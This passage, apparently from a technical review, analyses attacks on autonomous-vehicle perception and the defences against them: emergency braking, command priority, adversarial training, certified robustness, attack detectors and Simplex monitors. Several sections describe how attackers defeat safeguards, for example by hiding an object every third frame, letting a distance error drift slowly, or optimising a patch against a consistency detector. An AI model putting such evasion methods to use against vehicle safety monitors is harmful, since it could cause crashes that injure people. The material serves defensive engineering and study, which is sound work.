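Under the combined attack, more protection seems to prevent fewer accidents. The driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents. The driver, command limits and emergency braking together prevented 50% when braking used the deceived distance and 51.67% when it used the independent one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking having the highest priority in their simulation, which lets it override the driver, who handles lane departures better.

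The paper's results don't support this explanation. The driver and the command limits, with no emergency braking, prevented only 38.33% of accidents. The loss therefore appears before braking is added, and adding braking raises prevention by 12 to 13 percentage points. Braking on the deceived distance also came on too rarely to explain the whole loss. It came on in 15 of the 120 runs, but the full set of mechanisms prevented 23 fewer accidents than the driver alone. Even if braking had caused an accident in all 15 runs, eight accidents would still need another cause.

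That makes the command limits the obvious explanation, though it is hard to see how they would cause the extra accidents. The paper describes them as restricting acceleration and braking, but the extra accidents are lane departures, which rose from 22.5% to 54.17% of runs when the limits were used together with the driver. Forward collisions hardly changed, and the driver steered in 32.5% of runs with or without the limits. Under the distance attack alone, the same limits slightly improved the result. The pattern might come from a mistake in how the simulation merges the driver's commands with the limited ones, or from an error in the published table.

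More runs could settle it. Emergency braking can be off, deceived or independent, and the driver and the limits can each be on or off, which makes twelve combinations, of which the paper reports seven. The missing five include the two that would test its explanation directly, where the driver is on, the limits are off, and emergency braking is either deceived or independent. Anyone repeating the experiment should run those two first and log whose command reaches the brakes and the steering at each moment.

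A team designing a real vehicle might lower the priority of emergency braking if it accepted the published explanation. Based on these figures, that change would weaken a mechanism that was helping and leave the actual cause in place.

### A recovery model that exchanged one accident for another

The learned recovery model in Chen's comparison is a small recurrent network, a type of model that handles sequences. The team trained it on driving without attacks to predict the right throttle and steering from the last 0.2 seconds of data. While the car drives, software compares the model's prediction with OpenPilot's actual command and keeps a running total:

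new total = old total + difference − allowance (never below zero)

Small disagreements in normal driving stay within the allowance, so the total returns to zero. If a lasting disagreement raises the total above a threshold, the recovery model drives the car until its commands and OpenPilot's again differ by no more than the allowance.

The model received clean sensor data, the same advantage that independent emergency braking had. Under the distance attack, it cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.67%. But lane departures rose from 17.5% to 65.83%, so the model prevented only 32.5% of accidents overall, which a count of forward collisions alone would have missed.

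Each run counts at most one accident, so some of these cars may have left the lane only because they had not had the other kind of accident first. That cannot be the whole explanation, because independent emergency braking prevented both kinds under the same attack. The team built the model as a basic point of comparison, and its failure is only weak evidence about better-trained models. But it shows why tests of any mechanism have to count every kind of harm in the hazard analysis, including kinds the mechanism was not meant to affect.

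### Hidden, phantom, displaced and flickering objects

A phantom obstacle requires the opposite test, because the harm comes from braking unnecessarily. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated a car that detects objects with lidar, tracks them between frames and passes them to two simple controllers. One brakes hard when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and the other is an adaptive cruise control that keeps at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. The team ran each of six traffic situations 120 times with no errors added to the list of detected objects, then repeated them with four kinds of error added.

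Hidden objects caused the most collisions. When the car ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds during highway driving, the test car collided with it in 27.3% of runs. When the object reappeared, the controller treated it as new and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. Stop-and-go traffic led to fewer collisions, but the gap fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

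Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car never hit anything because the objects weren't real, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the headway dropped below 1.2 seconds right after the braking, which Ganiuly and colleagues treat as a sign of rear-end collision risk.

Displaced objects had milder effects. Distance estimates that were 20% too long delayed braking by half a second on average, and the time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs. Estimates that were too short made emergency braking 46.2% more frequent and slowed stop-and-go traffic by 8.1%.

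Flickering objects, which the lidar detected in one frame and lost in the next, made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs. This rose to 61.2% when another car had just cut in. Even small errors could cause this, because a fluctuation near the braking threshold is enough to switch the brakes on and off.

Some of the baseline figures conflict. Emergency braking, which starts when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, came on in 6.1% of the runs without errors, yet the shortest time to collision in any of those runs was 1.6 seconds. Peak braking "did not exceed" 6.0 metres per second squared, yet 4.8% of baseline events exceeded 6.5. The comparisons between conditions are probably more trustworthy than the absolute values. The 1.2-second trigger is also very late. At 50 mph it leaves 27 metres to a stationary obstacle, and a car that brakes at 6 metres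 per second squared needs 42 metres to stop.

False braking happens on real roads without any attacker. *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees vehicle regulations, describes a meeting where France's representative mentioned hundreds of reports to the French market surveillance authority. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) describes rear-end collisions and investigations in several EU states. Drivers' complaints don't establish how often false braking happens or what causes it. The UN has still set up a group to revise Regulation 152 by September 2028, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), its tasks include determining whether false activation can be avoided.

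### What three frames cost

Ganiuly's team then added three safeguards to the controllers without changing the perception software. The first allows emergency braking only after the lidar has detected the obstacle in three consecutive frames. The second limits how quickly the braking command can change. The third slows the car when its perception becomes unstable.

| Safeguard | Reported effect |
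|---|---|
| Three consecutive frames | 63.7% fewer false emergency brakings |
| Limit on changes in braking | Alternating braking gone in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Slower driving when perception is unstable | Highway collisions with hidden objects down from 27.3% to 9.4%, travel time up 6.8% |
| All of them together | 68.9% fewer collisions, 54.1% fewer false emergency brakings |

The full set of safeguards reduced false braking by less than the three-frame rule did alone. The other safeguards may interfere with the rule, or the two percentages may be averages over different situations. Ganiuly and colleagues do not discuss the difference or report how the three-frame rule alone affects braking for real obstacles, which a designer needs to know before adopting it.

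Part of that drawback is easy to calculate. The paper gives no frame rate, but at an assumed ten frames per second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. A car travelling at 50 mph covers 4.5 metres in that time. If it would otherwise have braked at 7 metres per second squared and stopped just short of a stationary obstacle, it would instead hit the obstacle at about 18 mph. Behind a car doing 30 mph, the gap shrinks by only 1.8 metres during the delay. At 20 frames per second, the rate of the camera in Zhou's experiments, both distances are halved.

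The loss is much larger when detection is unreliable. If the lidar detects a real obstacle in half of all frames, at random, the first detection takes two frames on average, and three detections in a row take fourteen. The extra twelve frames take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 mph travels 27 metres. An attacker who can make an object disappear in every third frame can prevent emergency braking entirely, because the count restarts each time before it reaches three.

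A more tolerant rule, such as three detections in the last five frames, removes that weakness but also accepts a phantom that flickers. Tests of any such rule should include errors that narrowly satisfy it and errors that narrowly fail it, since a competent attacker will look for both.

Requiring a detection to persist for several frames does not filter out a phantom that stays in view. In a simulation in *MirrorGuard* (2026), a tilted mirror produced a phantom car in the lidar data of a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The tracking software raised the phantom's probability of existence to nearly 1, and the vehicle stopped. Neither a three-frame nor a thirty-frame requirement would have prevented this. At one angle of tilt, all 88 stop messages listed the phantom as the reason.

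Hidden objects call for a different kind of persistence, in which the controller remembers a lost object for a second and assumes that it keeps moving as before. The controller would then not start from scratch when the object returns, so the attacker would have to hide the object for longer. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that hiding an object from a lidar already requires high continuity over time, while making it detect a fake one requires only medium continuity. However, remembered objects can be out of date, and a car may brake for a vehicle that has already left the lane.

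The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented a crash in which both problems combined without an attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions after each change, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

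The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then withheld braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. It struck the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. That worry was understandable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier incidents, although the NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking.

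Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, much as Ganiuly's second safeguard does. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared. Only 1.2 seconds remained, so the limit would have weakened the braking even without the delay. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which cuts the build-up time to 0.35 seconds. A designer who wants to stop brakes from switching rapidly on and off can limit how quickly they release without limiting how quickly they first engage.

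### Deciding which command wins

The car in Tempe also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and nobody had designed the brake module to choose between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

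Chen and Zhou both give emergency braking priority over the driver, but Regulation 152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt it with a deliberate action, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. Chen's team based their priority order on a supplier's blog and a university news article. Zhou's simulated driver responds to unexplained hard braking by releasing the brake and pressing the accelerator. In a car that follows the regulation, this would cancel a false alarm, but in the simulation emergency braking overrides it. Results for the driver and emergency braking together may therefore not apply to approved cars, especially for phantom obstacles.

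Drivers also have little time to interrupt emergency braking. The regulation requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before braking where the system can anticipate the collision that early, and a UNECE working party was considering in 2026 whether to drop that minimum. With the minimum warning, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react will not respond until after braking has begun, so the system's programmed priorities determine what happens in the first moments.

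Designers can set those priorities in the following steps:

1. List everything that can command the brakes, throttle or steering, and the data behind each command. Two sources that use the same deceived distance count as one source when they agree.
2. Set the order separately for the brakes, the throttle and the steering. Emergency braking has to block the throttle, but it has no reason to block a driver who is steering back into the lane.
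3. For each pair of sources that can disagree, ask what happens if the winner is the deceived one. If braking wins, a phantom can stop the car. If the driver wins, a panicked foot on the accelerator can cancel braking for a real pedestrian. The answer may depend on speed and on what is behind the car.
4. Keep limits on routine commands away from emergency ones. OpenPilot's limit of 3.5 metres per second squared suits a cruise control, but Regulation 152 requires emergency braking to demand at least 5. A design that sends every command through the same limit blocks its own emergency brake.
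5. Define exactly what counts as an override. It should come from the pedal, because a cruise control with a false distance also asks for acceleration, and the brake module must not mistake that request for the driver's. A driverless car needs another source of overrides or none at all.
6. Write down when a command ends. If one long distance reading is enough to release the brakes, an attacker needs only one. If the brakes hold until the car has stopped, one phantom leaves it standing in traffic.
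7. Run each mechanism alone, then in pairs, then all together, with and without the attack, and record which command reached each actuator. Count collisions from behind as well as in front.

Uber had to settle these questions before it resumed testing in December 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company removed the one-second delay and moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber and Volvo also agreed on how to prioritize competing braking commands depending on the circumstances. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased. Its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, and the company had restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this experience doesn't show how the changes would perform at the speed of the Tempe crash.

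## Hardening perception and detecting attacks without creating new hazards

Once measurements show which attacks get past the mechanisms already in the car, designers can try to protect perception itself. They can train the network to resist attacks, clean the image before the network receives it, prove that certain changes to the image can't alter the output, or add a detector that looks for signs of an attack. Each of these defenses can also make the car less safe by causing missed objects, late outputs or false alarms.

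### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, developers give the network attacked images together with the right answers. Madry and colleagues set out the usual objective in 2017:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct answer, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part represents the attacker, who searches for the change δ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst loss as small as possible, averaged over the training images.

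Developers cannot solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. After several rounds, developers update the weights once and move on to the next batch of images.

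PGD is also a strong attack on networks without this training. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (Al Islam and El-Wakeel, 2026), ten rounds of PGD against a small robot car's camera detector reduced the share of objects it found from 68% to 15%.

A hardened network is normally the same size as before, so it runs just as fast, but it loses accuracy on clean images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) reports that older defences for image retrieval lost about 15 to 26 percentage points. *FrameShield* (2025), which covers the detection of unusual events in video, still describes such a loss as intrinsic to robust optimisation. Newer results suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on the training method and on where the machine operates.

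Kira and colleagues worked on visual place recognition, in which a robot or vehicle estimates its location by finding the most similar picture in a database. They penalised the network whenever its description of an attacked image differed from the original network's description of the clean one. They set a limit in advance of losing no more than five points of clean accuracy on their validation images. Within that limit, one of their two networks went from 0% to 55.3% accuracy under attack. Ordinary adversarial training exceeded that figure only after losing 13 points of clean accuracy.

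The budget didn't hold on every image set. The table shows how often the same network's first match was correct on four other sets. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps.

| Test images | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 93.7% | 91.3% | 0% | 78.8% |
| MSLS | 74.5% | 65.1% | 0% | 45.5% |
| SPED | 92.6% | 69.0% | 0% | 47.5% |
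| Nordland | 90.7% | 71.9% | 0% | 27.6% |

SPED and Nordland include changes of season and light that differ greatly from the training data. Retraining itself causes part of the loss. The team's other network lost 6.5 points on Nordland when they retrained it without attacks.

By a rough calculation from these figures, if an attacker alters a fraction p of all images, hardening produces more correct matches overall when p ÷ (1 − p) exceeds the loss on clean images divided by the gain on attacked ones. This break-even point is 3% on Pitts30k but about 40% on Nordland, and no plausible attacker alters 40% of all the images a vehicle takes. The calculation undervalues hardening because an attacker picks the moments when an error is dangerous. Still, a team that measures the loss on clean images only in familiar conditions could miss that hardening loses more correct matches than it gains.

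Hardening also tends to work best against the attacks in the training set. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a camera detector to withstand patches on stop signs. The success rate of one such patch fell from 72.8% to 19%. On clean images, mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with both missed and false detections, fell only from 0.562 to 0.539. But square patches that hide people from the detector succeeded in 64.6% of images after the training, up from 58.7% before it.

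*ARMOR* (2026), which hardens the detection of cars in aerial images, reports average precision as well as the detector's confidence in the real cars. Confidence alone could be misleading because it could also rise if the detector started to report cars everywhere, and a vehicle with such a detector would brake for cars that aren't there.

### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning is meant to remove the attack from the image without changing the network. Some methods process the whole image, for example by compressing it to remove fine patterns. Others search for a region that looks like an adversarial patch, then smooth it or paint over it.

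Wu and colleagues tested several of these methods. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabeled it or put it in the wrong place. The delays below are approximate conversions based on the undefended detector's 15 milliseconds per image on an embedded computer.

| Cleaning method | Clean score | Stop sign, textured patch | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person, square patch | Added delay |
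|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 72.8% | 37.5% | 58.7% | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.537 | 75.1% | 36.0% | 56.7% | 85 ms |
| Smoothing of sharp textures | 0.472 | 52.1% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 1.5 ms |
| Finding and filling in patches | 0.558 | 72.8% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 69 ms |

The last method worked well on the square patches it was designed for but made no difference to either stop-sign patch. Smoothing was fast but reduced the share of ordinary objects detected from 51.5% to 43.6%. It also made the smooth patch more successful, probably because it blurred parts of the sign and left the patch largely intact.

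Delays of this size matter. The robot car in Al Islam and El-Wakeel's tests sent its images to a remote server. With a network delay of 100 milliseconds, it stopped at all three stop signs on its track, but with 150 milliseconds it stopped at none. A full-size car has a different control loop, so these thresholds won't apply to it, but a designer has to find the equivalent ones before adding a cleaning step that takes 70 or 85 milliseconds.

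### Guarantees for bounded changes and patches

*Certified robustness* means a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the network's answer. Interval bound propagation is one way to get such a proof. It starts with a range for each pixel, such as every value within ε of the original, and calculates the range of possible results at each layer. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for any other, no attack within ε can succeed. The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the method infeasible for complex networks or large images.

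Verification can also cover changes other than pixel noise. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies it to shifts in camera viewpoint, with an aircraft's runway classifier as the case study. Designers can pass verified bounds on perception errors to a safety filter, which then accounts for the worst error within those bounds.

Randomized smoothing scales better. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies every copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the votes only so far, which gives a guaranteed radius:

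r = (σ ÷ 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the radius is 0.58 when pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

That is a small radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, the guarantee covers less than half a brightness step per pixel value. It doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, so it doesn't cover a visible patch either.

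The method is also slow. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), certifying each image with 100,000 noisy copies took about 27 seconds on four graphics processors. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of almost ten times on standard image benchmarks. With a similar speed-up, the 27-second certification would still take nearly three seconds per image.

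Patches need a different kind of proof, and PatchCleanser is the best-known method. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one of them completely covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever the patch is. The procedure has three steps:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify every version. If all the answers agree, accept that answer.
2. If some answers differ, keep each dissenting mask in place and add every second mask in turn. If the answers now all agree with the dissenter, the first mask has probably hidden the patch, so accept the dissenter's answer.
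3. If no dissenter passes this test, accept the majority answer from the first step.

The proof requires that the network classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. This is hard for traffic signs because a mask may hide the number that distinguishes one speed limit from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) therefore trains the network on masked signs. Its best model raised the share of German test signs with a guarantee from 4.8% to 60%. The model classified 85.7% of cases correctly against actual patches. This figure is higher because the 60% is a lower limit for any patch of the assumed size.

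Processing all these masked versions takes time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker, a certified defence that applies masks to object detection, scored 0.557 for accuracy on clean images, against 0.562 for the plain detector. But it took nearly 97 times as long, or about 1.4 seconds per image on the same embedded computer. A car at 50 miles per hour travels 32 metres in that time. The textured stop-sign patch still succeeded against ObjectSeeker in 65.1% of images. The defence did worse when the patch overlapped its target, because a mask over the patch then hides part of the sign.

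Even a fast certificate would not show whether the current image is genuine. Cullen and colleagues point out that the guaranteed radius is the distance to the nearest input that changes the system's answer, whether or not the current answer is right. If an attacker has already made the system classify a stop sign as a speed limit, the system may issue a valid certificate for "speed limit".

Certified detection is meant to guarantee an alarm for any harmful patch, but it has a related gap. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that earlier methods could not certify images that the network misclassifies or whose masked versions receive different labels. According to *MRCert* (2026), mask-based detection methods give no guarantee after deployment, when nobody supplies the true label. The paper proposes certificates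 that also cover images already containing a patch. Until such methods prove practical on vehicles, a figure such as "60% certified" describes results on a test set, and the planner can't use it as a signal.

### Looking for contradictions

An attack detector leaves the original output unchanged and checks whether it makes sense. The simplest check is whether the output is consistent across frames. For example, a stop sign that gets larger in every frame shouldn't suddenly vanish.

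Wu and colleagues use this in a version of their defence that stays off until it is needed. Software tracks each object and predicts its next position. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system uses random numbers to generate up to ten varied copies of the detector, then searches for the object with them. Because the copies are not generated until then, an attacker can't prepare a patch for them in advance.

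While the copies are off, the system uses the ordinary detector's results, and the checks add about 3% to its running time. During an attack, the average time per image rises to about five times normal. On a private road, the team drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch succeeded in every frame between 8 and 4 metres against the undefended detector, but in only 5.8% of frames on average with the defence. In recordings from another vehicle and camera, the defence cut the attack's success rate only from 76% to 34.5%. The defence also must have detected the object at least once, and it doesn't address phantom objects.

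Another check, described in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), compares the outputs of two networks on the same image. One network draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. An object from one network matches an object from the other if their positions and labels agree. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of each network's objects that have a match. If one network finds ten objects, the other finds eight and six match, the shares are 60% and 75% and the score is 0.67.

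On driving images, one pair of networks averaged 0.91 without an attack and 0.1 or less when the team attacked either network. The detector doesn't alter the networks' clean accuracy, and both together process 20 frames a second. When the team tried RobustDet, a hardened design, on one of the networks, the score under attack rose from 0.18 to 6.2 out of 100, but the clean score fell from 30.2 to 19.8.

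Comparing different sensors should be a stronger defense, since a printed patch doesn't normally affect a radar. But *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the frustum attack, which places false lidar points where they agree with the camera image, so the comparison doesn't detect them.

A detector can also reject changes that are physically impossible. In the simulated attack on OpenPilot, the error in the distance estimate jumped from 15 to 38 metres between two frames. No vehicle can move 23 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a crude speed limit would expose the jump. An attacker could instead let the error grow by 10 centimetres per frame, which adds 10 metres in 10 seconds at ten frames a second. The speed limit would miss this because it looks just like a lead car driving slightly faster.

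### What 3.6 false alarms an hour would do

Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second and wrongly raises an alarm on one frame in 10,000. That sounds excellent, but there are 36,000 frames in an hour:

36,000 × 1/10,000 = 3.6 false alarms an hour

If every alarm causes a hard stop, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. If the vehicle behind hits it in one of every thousand such stops, the detector causes a collision every 278 hours of driving, or about every nine months for someone who travels an hour a day. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 36 of these collisions daily. If a real attack occurs once in 10,000 hours, there are 36,000 false alarms for every true one, even if the detector detects every attack.

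To reduce false alarms to one in 10,000 hours, the detector can flag only one clean frame in 360 million. Showing this rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false stops, but errors in successive frames are not independent because the frames show nearly the same scene. Low sun or an odd billboard that confuses the detector in one frame will probably confuse it again a tenth of a second later. False stops are therefore likely to occur more often than once in 28 million hours, which would be the rate if errors were independent and the chance of three in a row were one in a trillion.

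Suppose that each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame. Runs of false alarms then last two frames on average, so 3.6 alarms an hour make 1.8 runs. A quarter of these runs last at least three frames, which leaves 0.45 false stops an hour, or one every 2.2 hours. The rule therefore cuts false stops by a factor of four, not the factor of a hundred million predicted by the calculation that assumed independent frames. Errors can also be correlated between two detectors that use the same camera, because glare can affect both at once.

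Even a detector with a high overall score can miss many attacks if false alarms must be rare. The best pair of networks in Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's tests reached an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a random clean image looks more consistent than a random attacked one 99.9% of the time. If the scores for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with one false alarm in 10,000 clean frames would catch about 74% of attacked frames. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with an AUC of 95% would catch about 8%.

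False alarms matter much less if the response is mild. When Wu and colleagues' system wrongly flags an attack, it uses some extra computing time and the car keeps driving.

### Attackers who aim at the detector

Designers sometimes hope that a monitor for unusual inputs will also catch attacks. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) reviewed such monitors when they were fairly new. Some estimate how uncertain the network is, for instance by running it 128 times with random parts switched off. Others test whether an image resembles the training data. The review explicitly treated deliberate manipulation as a security concern, not a safety one.

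That division matters because snow and fog don't adapt to the monitor. An attacker who knows the monitor can include it in the search for a good attack:

attacker's goal = wrong output + weight × normal-looking monitor score

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit attacked their own detector in this way. The adapted attack raised the consistency score of attacked images from at most 0.1 to 0.52 and lowered the detector's AUC to 0.95, while both networks still lost nearly all their accuracy. By the bell-curve estimate above, the detector, which had looked nearly perfect, would now miss more than nine in ten attacked frames at the chosen false-alarm rate.

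Adapting to a defence doesn't always help the attacker. When Wu and colleagues designed a patch to also keep their varied detectors in agreement, it became less successful, apparently because the two aims conflicted. Attackers who knew the defence but didn't pursue the second aim raised their success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7% against the version that always runs the copies.

An anomaly detector may need hardening too. *FrameShield* applies adversarial training to one, but this reduces its accuracy on clean inputs, which can mean more false alarms. An attacker may also want to set off the detector, and a strange pattern on a bridge could do so without deceiving the perception network.

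### Comparing defences with a single score

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, propose a score for choosing between defences, the Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score:

AS-ADS = (R + A + I + E) ÷ 4 × 5

R stands for real-time response, A for adaptability to new attacks, I for interpretability and E for efficient use of computing resources. Each gets between 0 and 1 point, and the result is rounded to the nearest half. For example, a defence that works only on stored batches gets 0 for R, and one that runs in real time on a vehicle's own computer gets 1. Only one of the 30 defences scored in the review reaches 5.0. It masks suspicious regions and paints over them.

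The criteria are reasonable engineering concerns, and a common rubric is better than comparing papers by their headline accuracy. But none of the criteria measures false alarms or lost accuracy on clean images. A detector with 3.6 false alarms an hour scores the same as an otherwise identical detector with one a year, and a cleaning method's score doesn't drop if it occasionally paints over a real pedestrian.

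Another problem with averaging is that strengths can make up for a fatal weakness. A defence that can't run in real time still scores 3.75 before rounding if it gets perfect scores on everything else. Interpretability also counts as much as speed, although an explanation is of little use to a driverless car facing an imminent collision and more useful to the engineers who investigate afterwards.

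The marks are also uncertain. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rate certified defences as a group low on adaptability because the guarantees hold only for bounded attacks, yet they give PatchCleanser, a certified defence, full marks for adaptability. With a mark of 0.25 instead, its overall score would fall from 4.5 to 3.5.

A safer procedure is to set limits first and use the score only for defences that meet all of them:

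- The loss of clean accuracy, measured in the weather, light and places where the machine will operate.
- False alarms per hour of operation, together with what the machine does after each one.
- The success rate of an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.
- The distance the machine travels during the longest added delay.

The limits on delay and needless stops depend on the machine. A warehouse robot moving at walking pace can tolerate a half-second delay and a few needless stops a day, but a truck on a motorway can't.

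## Separating a safety mechanism from the function it guards

No hardened network or attack detector stops every attack, so a car also needs a safety mechanism that still works when perception is wrong. How well that mechanism works depends largely on what it shares with the function it guards. In Chen's distance attack, emergency braking prevented 100% of accidents when it used independent data and 19.17% when it used data altered by the attack.

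### How a Simplex system decides

The Simplex architecture is a common way to guard an untrusted controller. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner drives, and the instructor takes over before a mistake becomes irreversible.

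In a Simplex system, the learner is a controller that nobody has verified, often a neural network. A simple, verified fallback and a monitor do the instructor's job. At each control step:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The learned controller and the fallback each compute a command.
3. The monitor checks whether the state is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still bring the machine to safety.
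4. If it is, a switch sends the learned controller's command to the motors. Otherwise the switch sends the fallback's command.
5. Once the fallback has control, it keeps it until the machine is well inside the region. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly and destabilise the machine.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. Their monitor calculates one number:

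instability index = xᵀPx

Here x lists the two angles and two rotation speeds that describe the pendulum, and P is a matrix of weights. The team chose P to make the region where the index is below 1 as large as possible while keeping that region within the states the fallback can recover from. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when the index drops below 0.1.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle is in the recoverable region while it can still stop in time. At 50 mph, with brakes that take 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 44 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 2.2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking when the obstacle is about 46 metres away, or slightly farther if the learned controller might be accelerating.

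Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this kind of look-ahead, because one bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. They left it out to save computing time. Their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

### What needs verification

The main attraction of Simplex is that nobody has to prove anything about the neural network, its training or the large software libraries that run it. Engineers have to verify these parts instead:

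- The fallback, which must succeed from every state in the recoverable region.
- The boundary of that region, because a state wrongly counted as recoverable can lead to an accident.
- The monitor and the switch, including how quickly they react.
- The sensors and software that supply the monitor's data.
- The barrier that stops the learned side from interfering with any of these.

Verification still takes a lot of work, and "verified" can mean different things. To check the pendulum's boundary, Nesti and colleagues sampled states along it in simulation while varying the physical parameters by 5%. They found no state from which the fallback couldn't recover, but they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. For machines too complex for this kind of mathematics, they suggest a safety envelope of simple limits on speed and distance from obstacles.

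Even a perfect monitor protects only against the hazards that its definition of safety covers. For example, a safety envelope based on distances to nearby obstacles would probably not cover a descending staircase.

### Separate computing

A neural network usually runs on a large operating system such as Linux, together with software from many suppliers. An intruder who gets in through any of this software might be able to disable a monitor on the same system. Putting the monitor on its own computer prevents this but adds weight, cost and power consumption.

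Nesti and colleagues put the neural network and its safety mechanism on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between virtual machines. The "rich" machine runs the neural network. The "safe" machine reads the safety-relevant sensors, runs the monitor and fallback, and is the only one that can command the motors. Each machine has its own processor cores and memory, and the two exchange data only through channels that the hypervisor controls.

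On the pendulum, the safe machine runs a small real-time operating system and needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the neural network, including its calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest trip met the deadline by only about 24 microseconds, and the measurements don't prove that no trip could take longer. But a late answer isn't necessarily dangerous, because the monitor also checks for fresh commands and can switch to the fallback when none arrives.

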